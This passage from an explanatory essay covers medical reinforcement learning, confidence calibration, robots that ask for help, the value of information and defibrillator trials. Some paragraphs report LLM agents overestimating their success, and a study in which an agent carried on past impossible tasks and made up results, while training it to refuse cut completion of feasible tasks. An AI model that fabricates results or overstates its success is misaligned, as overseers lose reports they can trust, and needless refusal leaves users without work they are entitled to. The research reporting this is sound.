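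In a comparison using a common reward, none of the five families clearly beat the doctors. Rhee then varied the reward for one algorithm. Some versions produced an apparent gain, and adding a penalty for early deterioration made it larger and statistically stronger. To find the source of the gain, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, then corrected the reward to count only the difference between actual and predicted disability.

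| How the policy was scored | Apparent gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| The same, with both parts corrected for prognosis | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Disability at one year, corrected for prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

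The correction removed about three-quarters of the largest three-month gain and all of the one-year gain. The one-year comparison better isolates the correction's effect, because the corrected three-month reward also omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. Even the uncorrected gains were tiny. One point on the seven-level disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about a sixteenth of a point.

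In principle, subtracting a forecast made before treatment should not change the difference between two fixed policies, since both start with the same patients. But the gain vanished, which suggests, as Rhee argues, that it had come from differences in how ill the patients were rather than from the learned policy. Training the policy on a different reward could also explain part of the change. Rhee estimates that the correction may have removed up to 27% of any true benefit, but even then the true benefit would be very small.

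The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, far above the 1.46 in OVISS. But E-values concern hidden factors, and the problem Rhee identified involved severity that the hospitals had recorded. Rhee also used a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error, so a trivial gain can get a high E-value if it is estimated precisely. Other checks gave more reason for doubt, as the effective sample size under importance sampling was 0.21% of the patients and a direct analysis found no significant reduction in further strokes.

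These results don't show that the gains reported for sepsis come from confounding. Nearly all the recorded features of the stroke patients were the same at both decisions, so the program could learn little from how patients responded. And more than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat were already getting the drugs that guidelines recommend, which left little to improve. But Rhee found that three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, had neither reported fitted Q evaluation nor corrected their rewards for prognosis, so readers can't tell how much of the reported gains would remain if they had.

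### Errors in timing

Cutting a hospital stay into time steps can put causes and effects in the wrong order. Suppose a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the patient's blood pressure is normal by 11:00. If the program averages all readings from 8:00 to 12:00 and treats the result as the patient's state when the doctor chose the drug, that state will include the drug's benefit, and the doctor will appear to have given a vasopressor to someone who hardly needed it. *Off by a beat* examines how this kind of misalignment affects reinforcement learning for sepsis.

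Pei and colleagues avoid the error by pairing each state with the treatment given in the following four hours, but the state can then be out of date. If a patient's blood pressure collapses an hour into the interval, clinicians will treat the collapse, but the record will pair that treatment with the earlier, better readings.

Shorter steps reduce both problems. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies learned with steps of one or two hours, rather than the conventional four, performed best overall. However, one-hour steps involve four times as many decisions as four-hour steps, and importance sampling multiplies a ratio for each decision.

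Dividing records into fixed steps of any length also hides the irregular timing of real care. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested policies on simulated patients. Policies trained on a regular schedule adapted poorly when the intervals between decisions varied. Standard evaluation on past records did not detect this weakness when the records were divided into the same regular steps.

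If a dataset merges patient histories that would have different weights in the evaluation, the policy's value cannot in general be recovered from it, even with more data. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove this in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, but only for a single decision and on the assumption that the analyst knows exactly how the original decisions were made. No one has such exact knowledge of how doctors make decisions.

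### What careful design can achieve

Researchers who defend the approach accept most of these criticisms and argue that better design can answer them. The best evidence for this comes from Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They studied 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed oxygen, and trained a policy to decide each day whether to give a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. They used stays from 2015 to 2018 for training and stays from 2019 for testing.

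The program sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, the choice of treatment made little difference to the estimated outcome, so the policy left it to the doctors. In another 22, the policy was to do what most doctors did. In the remaining two, doctors gave the drug about a third of the time, while the policy was always to give it.

This restraint made it possible to evaluate the policy. Wherever the policy copies the doctors' probabilities exactly, the ratio is 1 and the weights do not change. The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 stays, compared with two or three patients in the sepsis studies. When the researchers removed the 36-state rule, no policy had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data, and they could not evaluate any of the policies reliably.

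Across all the test patients, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval just included no change. Among patients who passed through either of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample of 550 out of 2,152. Those patients tended to be older and to have mild kidney problems, which the researchers suggest may have made doctors hesitate. If doctors also held back because of something missing from the records, the estimate could be wrong. Lee, Tang and colleagues describe their result as a way to choose which policies deserve a prospective study.

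Restricting a policy to familiar actions is not enough by itself. Pei and colleagues drew their doses from a model of what doctors do, and their effective sample size was still 1.9. The diuretic policy also had only one yes-or-no decision a day, for at most eight days. The more a policy changes current practice, the less a designer can learn about it from past records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends checking how well the data cover a policy's choices, and not deploying the policy if coverage is poor.

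The OVISS researchers relied more on sensitivity analysis. They varied the length of the time steps, the discount factor and the reward, added information about each hospital, and found similar associations in three outside datasets. Murray and colleagues praise the breadth of this testing. The tests are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one modelling choice or one hospital, but the same hidden factor could affect all the datasets. The OVISS researchers also tested for an effect on whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, where none should exist. That test would probably miss hidden differences in severity, since sicker patients are more likely to die in both kinds of block.

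### Tests on new patients

Neither the AI Clinician policy nor the OVISS policy appears to have been tested in a randomised trial. Murray and colleagues note that OVISS reported no prospective use. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider field in May in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* and found that most evidence on AI for individual fluid treatment was still retrospective.

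Doctors disagree about what OVISS has established without such a trial. Romain Pirracchio, its senior author, told HospiMedica, in *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*, that the results show an individualised rule can improve outcomes. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Achamallah's reading fits the evidence better. The researchers compared their rule with simpler ones, but Murray and colleagues object that the simpler rules started vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest. A fixed rule to start it early might do as well as the learned rule.

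Two trials are testing earlier vasopressin, though neither uses the learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the larger one, VASSPR, which assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The OVISS rule started it at a median of 0.2. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, VASSPR has 2,050 participants and was due to complete its main data collection in July 2026. No results appear to be public yet. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes the other trial, a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that uses software in the medical record to assign about 300 patients to early or standard treatment. It mainly aims to show that the software can produce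 two groups who start the drug at different doses.

If patients in VASSPR do better with the lower threshold, that would support the general advice from OVISS to start sooner, but it would not show that a program should choose when to start for each patient. Testing that would require a trial in which some hospitals follow the learned policy and others follow a fixed early threshold, with deaths as the main outcome.

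## Checking how far the system's confidence can be trusted

Suppose the system in the worked example puts q at 0.5, but the true value is 0.3. For a patient with p at 0.3, it calculates that giving the drug will gain 5 points on average, when it will actually lose 1. It will also wrongly treat every other patient whose p lies between 0.20, the threshold it uses, and 0.33, the threshold it should use. Checking the calculation would not reveal this error, so someone has to compare the system's stated probabilities with actual outcomes.

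### Measuring calibration

If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. To check this, a reviewer sorts past predictions into groups with similar probabilities and compares each group's average prediction with the share that came true. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose the system treated 200 patients, and later tests showed that all of them had the condition. It put q at 0.5 for 100 of them, and the drug worked in 30. It put q at 0.8 for the other 100, and the drug worked in 70. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1:

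Expected calibration error = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each prediction and its result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. These 200 predictions score 0.235, and the correct figures of 0.3 and 0.7 would have scored 0.21. Predicting 0.5 for every action always scores 0.25, so predictions that score higher than 0.25 are less useful than having no predictions and assuming even odds.

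A reviewer needs to measure how well the system's predictions separate successes from failures (discrimination, measured for example by the AUC) as well as how well they are calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a system that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions do not separate one case from another. If the drug system gave every patient the average probability, it would have to treat all of them or none. Lin and colleagues add that the expected calibration error depends on how the reviewer groups the predictions, so regrouping them can change which of two methods looks better.

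### Confidence in an answer and confidence in an action

Most methods for measuring a language model's confidence come from question answering, where all that matters is whether the answer is right. A system that acts needs to estimate how likely its action is to have the intended effect, which also depends on tools, other people and the state of the world. A software agent can choose the right command and still fail because the server is down.

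A system can forecast outcomes accurately and still be wrong about how much its action helps. Suppose it estimates that an untreated patient has a 30% chance of the loss (p = 0.3) and that the drug would prevent half of these losses (q = 0.5). It would then predict that 85% of treated patients escape the loss. If 85% do, the forecast looks perfect, but the result would be the same if p were really 0.15 and the drug did nothing.

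A system cannot reliably multiply its confidence in each step to get its confidence in the whole task, even if its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the chance is one in two, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

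An agent may also identify an obstacle and carry on regardless. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 26. The researchers then searched for better instructions and control software for the same model, rewarding only correct refusals. On the tasks used in the search, the score rose from 45% to 94%. A similar search on customer-service tasks did not improve refusals in new cases, and the share of feasible tasks completed fell from 59% to 28%.

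Few tests would reveal such problems. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks and found only five that test whether an agent can anticipate an action's effects, and three that test whether it can verify the outcome.

### How well agents predict their own success

Language-model agents mostly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated this probability before, during and after the work.

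| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUC before the work | AUC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work seem to separate successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution is reassuring even when it is wrong. Telling the estimator to look for bugs cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. A standard statistical correction cut it to 0.01, but neither change made that model better at telling good work from bad. A second opinion from another model would not have helped much either, because all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks before the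 work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These were leading models in February 2026, and newer ones may do better. In October, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting, then ran each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its average success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. Both models gave themselves an 88% chance on one task, which GLM-5.2 solved 26 times out of 32 and Qwen3.5-9B never solved.

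Overconfidence matters because agents act on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models were offered nine programming jobs in a row, and earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too much work. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and earned more, even though it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. Like these models, the drug system with q at 0.5 applies a sound rule to a wrong number.

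Watching an agent's confidence change during a task may not help. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence usually fell, but by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step according to how close its stated confidence was to the task's eventual result. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to start than for deciding when to stop. In recordings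 from two of the three test environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence.

### When more data would help

Whether the system should wait depends partly on whether its doubt about q comes from chance or lack of knowledge. If only chance remains, waiting cannot improve the decision, and the patient may get worse in the meantime. When a test could identify a resistant strain, waiting may be justified if the result comes in time and is worth the delay.

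A single probability cannot show whether doubt comes from chance or from a lack of data. Training several models on the available data can help distinguish them. If all the models put q at 0.5, the doubt is probably due to chance. If they put it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is the same, but more data could settle the disagreement. Lin and colleagues note that this method fails for a single deployed language model, because there is no disagreement to measure and all the doubt looks like chance. What counts as chance can also change. Noise in a sensor reading looks like chance at the time, but a second reading may reduce it.

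How the system responds should depend on why it is unsure. If an instruction has several meanings, the system should ask the user. If it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns unreliable confidence into a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It has four steps:

1. Collect held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in training, and label the right option in each.
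2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the system's confidence in the right option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With N cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the cut-off is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In each new case, keep every option for which 1 minus the confidence is no higher than the cut-off.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the robot assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal bowl, it keeps both options. If it assigns 0.90 to the plastic bowl, it keeps only that one.

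The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being in the lowest 18. This requires the new case to come from the same source as the held-out ones, but the system's confidence doesn't have to be accurate.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this method in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The researchers set the cut-off using 400 held-out cases.

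In a test with a kitchen robot, the target was success in 85% of cases. The robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help, and it asked in 67% of trials. But it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. With GPT-3.5 as the language model instead, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the robot needed help in 86% of cases but its plans were still right in 87%, so poorer confidence estimates led to more questions rather than more errors.

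The guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a system can fall short of the target in one group while exceeding it in another. For example, a system that is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children reaches 90% overall if four patients in five are adults. To address this, the designer can name the groups in advance and set a separate cut-off for each, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes. For a 95% guarantee, each group needs at least 19 held-out cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can extend an exact guarantee to every individual without further assumptions about the data.

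Averaging matters even more when a system sometimes acts without help, as the kitchen robot did in about a third of trials. A guarantee of 85% over all trials would still hold if every error fell in that third, and nearly half of the robot's unsupervised choices would then be wrong. The actual error rate for those choices may be much lower, but the guarantee does not ensure that.

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of questions and to account for whether actions succeed. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether the robot can complete an action safely in its surroundings, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options in the set. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the chosen action will work. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A language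 model then compares these descriptions with the instruction and can also choose "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. This comes closer to measuring confidence in an action's effect, though it still depends on the robot's predictions of what its movements will do.

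### Unfamiliar situations and faulty sensors

Every method so far assumes that new cases resemble old ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots outside controlled settings will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations, so they need monitors that warn of failure during operation.

Such a monitor needs a limit above which it raises the alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) records the highest uncertainty score in each held-out run and sets the limit so that 90% of those runs stay within it. If those runs were all successful, about one successful run in ten would still cause a false alarm. The rate can be much higher on real robots, where one method it tested raised false alarms in about 60% of successful runs.

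A monitor for unfamiliar situations can also miss a faulty sensor, because the false readings may look ordinary. Suppose a sensor in the drug system sticks at a value typical of very ill patients, so p is 0.95 even for a healthy patient. Each dose does that patient 10 points of harm, and since the reading never improves, the system may give another dose.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its automated flight-control system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall. On 29 October 2018, a misaligned sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

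In its final report on Lion Air Flight 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor, "making it vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor", as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. Any confidence MCAS could have calculated from that sensor alone would have been high. The aircraft had a second sensor, and World of Aviation reported that Boeing's redesign compares the two. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but it is enough reason for a system like MCAS not to act.

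The designers had also relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also had not examined the effect of repeated false activations. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Albright (2019), in *case study lion air 610*, objects that blaming the design can obscure the need for better pilot training. The investigators also found faults in training and maintenance, but a designer who relies on people to correct the system should test how often and how quickly they do so.

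### Checks a reviewer can run

Checking calibration is most useful near the action threshold, because an error matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose the drug system correctly gives 900 patients a p of 0.02, but gives another 100 a p of 0.25 when the true figure is 0.12. The expected calibration error is only 0.013, which looks excellent. But with q at 0.5, the system treats all 100 and loses an average of 4 points on each, so all its decisions to treat are wrong. Stating 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7 would be a larger error, but the system would be right to treat the patient either way.

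A reviewer should also check subgroups. If the system gives everyone a p of 0.3, and the true figure is 0.45 for older patients and 0.15 for an equal number of younger ones, its calibration looks perfect overall. Yet treating a younger patient loses 2.5 points. Errors at different stages of a task can also offset each other. Lin and colleagues found that an agent's underconfidence at some stages partly concealed its overconfidence near the end. The reviewer should separately check cases in which the system acted without asking anyone, for the reason shown in the kitchen robot example.

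To test the system under changed conditions, the reviewer can use records from another hospital or a later year, and can freeze or disconnect one sensor at a time. The system's confidence should fall at least as far as its success rate. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, all three models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks, but not by enough, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points.

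All these checks need enough cases. Among 100 treated patients with p at 0.3, about 21 will suffer the loss if q is 0.3, compared with 15 if q is 0.5, and chance could easily produce that difference. Among 1,000 such patients, the figures are about 210 and 150, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. A reviewer who has only a few dozen cases near the threshold should report the calibration there as unknown.

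## Acting now, waiting or finding out more

Even a well-calibrated system can be very unsure whether a drug will work. Take again the case in which q is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, so that treating the patient at p = 0.3 either loses 7 points or gains 17. If the system could learn q first, it would give the drug only when q was 0.9:

Gain from deciding now: 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × (−7) = 5

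Gain from learning q first: 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 0 = 8.5

Value of information: 8.5 − 5 = 3.5

The value of information is the average improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Perfect information about q is worth 3.5 points to this decision, so no test of q can be worth more. Suppose a test identifies the correct value of q 80% of the time, whichever value that is. After a favourable result, treating gains 0.8 × 17 − 0.2 × 7 = 12.2 points on average. After an unfavourable result, treating loses 2.2 points on average, so the system withholds the drug. The two results are equally likely, so the average gain with the test is 6.1 points. Without the test it is 5, so the test is worth 1.1 points.

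The system then has to subtract the harm done by getting the information, which in an emergency comes mostly from delay. If the delay needed to learn q exactly harms the patient by 2 points, waiting gains 6.5 on average and the system should wait. If the delay harms the patient by 4 points, waiting gains only 4.5 and the system should act now.

Delay can also make the drug less effective. If waiting lowers the higher value of q from 0.9 to 0.7, treating after the delay gains 11 points instead of 17. Waiting is still slightly better than treating now, at 5.5 points. If that value of q falls to 0.6, waiting gains only 4 points.

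### When information is worth having

Information has no value for a choice it could not change. Suppose a test of q is right 70% of the time. After an unfavourable result, there is still a 30% chance that q is 0.9, so treating would gain 0.3 × 17 − 0.7 × 7 = 0.2 points on average. The system would therefore give the drug whatever the result. The test has to be right more than about 71% of the time to be worth anything.

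For a single, final choice, only the mean of q mattered. When the system can learn first, the spread matters too:

| Possible values of q (equally likely) | Gain from treating now | Gain at each value | Value of learning q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 5 | +2 or +8 | 0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5 | −1 or +11 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 5 | −4 or +14 | 2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 5 | −7 or +17 | 3.5 |

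So a wide range for q is a reason to investigate only if part of the range lies below one third, the point below which treating this patient is no longer worthwhile.

The system could also test for the condition instead of the drug's efficacy. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give a formula for the value of a diagnostic test. For a patient whom the system would otherwise treat, the benefit of the test is that some people without the condition avoid the drug, and the drawback is that some people with the condition miss it. With H at 10, B at 40 and the same test as before (90% detection, 10% false alarms):

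Value of the test = 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 5.1

For patients below the action threshold, the test helps by finding people to treat, but it also produces false alarms. Böttcher and Felder trace that half of the formula to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the profit from forecasting tornadoes. The test is worth most at the threshold, where the system has least reason to prefer either choice. In the worked example, it is worth 6.4 points at p = 0.2, compared with 2.7 at p = 0.1 and 2.5 at p = 0.5.

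So an imperfect test for the condition is worth more here than perfect knowledge of the drug. The two values can't be added, because learning q is worthless once the system is certain that the patient has the condition. Treating then breaks even if q is 0.1 and gains 80 points if q is 0.9, so the system can give the drug in both cases.

Giving the drug and stopping early if it fails is another way to learn q, but it exposes the patient to the drug. A regulator may require a system to obtain a patient's health records regardless of the calculation's result.

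### Gathering evidence until it is enough

A system that can repeat a test has to decide when to stop. Abraham Wald worked out a method during the Second World War, when the usual way to inspect munitions was to test a fixed number from each batch. His sequential test calculates a ratio after every result:

Ratio = probability of the results so far if q is 0.9 / probability of the same results if q is 0.1

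The system gives the drug if the ratio rises above an upper limit, withholds it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests again. With the test that is right 80% of the time, each favourable result multiplies the ratio by 4 and each unfavourable one divides it by 4. For error rates of 5% in both directions, Wald's limits are about 19 and 1/19, so the system stops when one kind of result outnumbers the other by three. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

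An error rate of 5% is only a convention. The limits should depend on what each error costs and what each further test costs, and for the drug system they can be calculated:

| Cost of each test | Treat when favourable results lead by | Withhold when unfavourable results lead by | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | Treat without testing | – | 5.0 |

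The system needs more evidence to withhold the drug than to give it, because withholding a drug that works gives up 17 points, while giving one that mostly doesn't work loses 7. As the penalty for testing rises, the evidence limits for giving and withholding the drug move closer together, until the system should not test at all.

These figures assume that errors in different tests are independent. Running the same test twice on one contaminated blood sample will probably give the same wrong answer twice, so the second result should count for almost nothing.

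### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implanted defibrillator uses a crude version of this procedure. Fleeman and Aleong (2019) explain in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* that the device responds when the heart rate stays above a set limit for a set time. A fast rate is an unreliable sign, since exercise or a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers can also cause it. The device can respond with a shock or with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that often stops a fast rhythm without a shock. Doctors once set these devices to respond as quickly as possible. Three studies tested whether the devices should wait longer or respond only to faster rhythms.

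The earliest, PREPARE, followed 700 patients whose implanted defibrillators (ICDs) had more lenient settings, including a limit of 182 beats a minute. It compared them with patients from earlier trials, according to *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*. De Sensi and colleagues report that 9% of the PREPARE patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of the others. Because a device that never fired would also reduce shocks, PREPARE's main measure also counted fainting and untreated dangerous rhythms, as *Strategic Programming of Detection and Therapy Parameters in Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators Reduces Shocks* explains. Neither increased. But PREPARE was not randomized, and other changes in care between the studies may have contributed.

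MADIT-RIT removed that doubt by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) gives the settings and results:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Response at 170–199 beats a minute | After 2.5 seconds | Monitoring only | After 60 seconds |
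| Response at 200 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds (2.5 from 250 beats) |
| Had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had an inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

In the high-rate group, inappropriate treatment occurred at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.21). The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.85). These devices mostly ignored slower rhythms instead of waiting to see how those rhythms developed, so the result is better evidence about where to set the threshold than about the value of waiting.

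The delayed group gives more direct evidence on waiting. Its hazard ratio for inappropriate treatment was almost as low, at 0.24. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.56, but the interval of 0.30 to 1.02 just includes 1, the value for no difference.

Waiting helped because many episodes end by themselves. With the delay, the share of patients who received appropriate treatment fell from 22% to 6%, and fainting was no more common. If every dangerous rhythm had continued, the share would have stayed at 22%, because the delayed devices would have treated the same patients a little later. De Sensi and colleagues cite a later analysis of the trial, which also found that many rhythms stopped during the longer wait and that the device treated those that continued.

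The reason fewer patients died is less clear. The number of inappropriate shocks hardly changed, and most of the reduction in inappropriate treatment was in pacing. The American College of Cardiology suggests that unnecessary pacing may itself be harmful, but calls the results "hypothesis generating". Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients in which inappropriate shocks caused by atrial fibrillation, a disturbance in the upper chambers of the heart, were associated with a higher risk of death, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. A shock may therefore be more a sign of a sicker heart than a cause of death. The MADIT-RIT percentages also amount to only about 34 deaths in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

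ADVANCE III, which tested only a longer wait, did not find fewer deaths. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that responded after either 18 of 24 or 30 of 40 heartbeats were too fast. At 188 beats a minute, the limit in the trial, these waits last at least six and ten seconds. NEJM's *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks* (2013) reports that the devices with the longer wait delivered 346 treatments in total, compared with 557 for the others. Most of the difference was again in pacing, and the reduction in shocks could have been due to chance.

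*Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (American College of Cardiology, 2014) reports 5.5 deaths per 100 patients per year when the defibrillator waited longer before treating, and 6.3 when it did not. With the longer wait, there were also fewer hospital stays (42.1 compared with 51.7) but more cases of fainting (3.1 compared with 1.9). The difference in fainting may be due to chance, but fainting is the harm one would expect if some patients had needed treatment sooner. A later study at one hospital, *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, found similar rates of fainting and death after doctors changed devices to higher limits and longer waits, though its comparison group was past patients.

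The drug system can benefit from waiting in the same way. Among 1,000 patients with p at 0.3, treating everyone immediately gains an average of 5 points per patient when q is 0.5. Suppose that within a minute the readings of 500 of the 700 patients without the condition return to normal, while all 300 with the condition stay abnormal. If the delay lowers q to 0.4, treating only the 500 patients whose readings are still abnormal gains 300 × 100 × 0.4 − 500 × 10 = 7,000 points, or 7 for each of the original 1,000. Waiting is better as long as q stays above one third.

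A device can sometimes get better information without waiting. Fleeman and Aleong describe defibrillators that compare the shape of each heartbeat's electrical signal with a stored normal one. One manufacturer's devices withhold a shock if at least three of the last eight beats match. Accepting looser matches increases the risk of withholding a shock that the patient needs. Extra data doesn't always help. Doctors can add a second wire that senses the heart's upper chambers to help the device recognise false alarms, but pooled studies found no reduction in inappropriate shocks.

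### Software agents that decide when to ask

Software agents often find out more by asking the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, whereas asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about the user that couldn't affect the choice.

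Many agents ask questions until their confidence reaches a fixed level, which ignores both the importance of the decision and the cost of asking. The method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, takes account of both:

1. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and works out the best action on those probabilities.
2. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is and revises the probabilities for that answer.
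3. It averages the value of the best action over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
4. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

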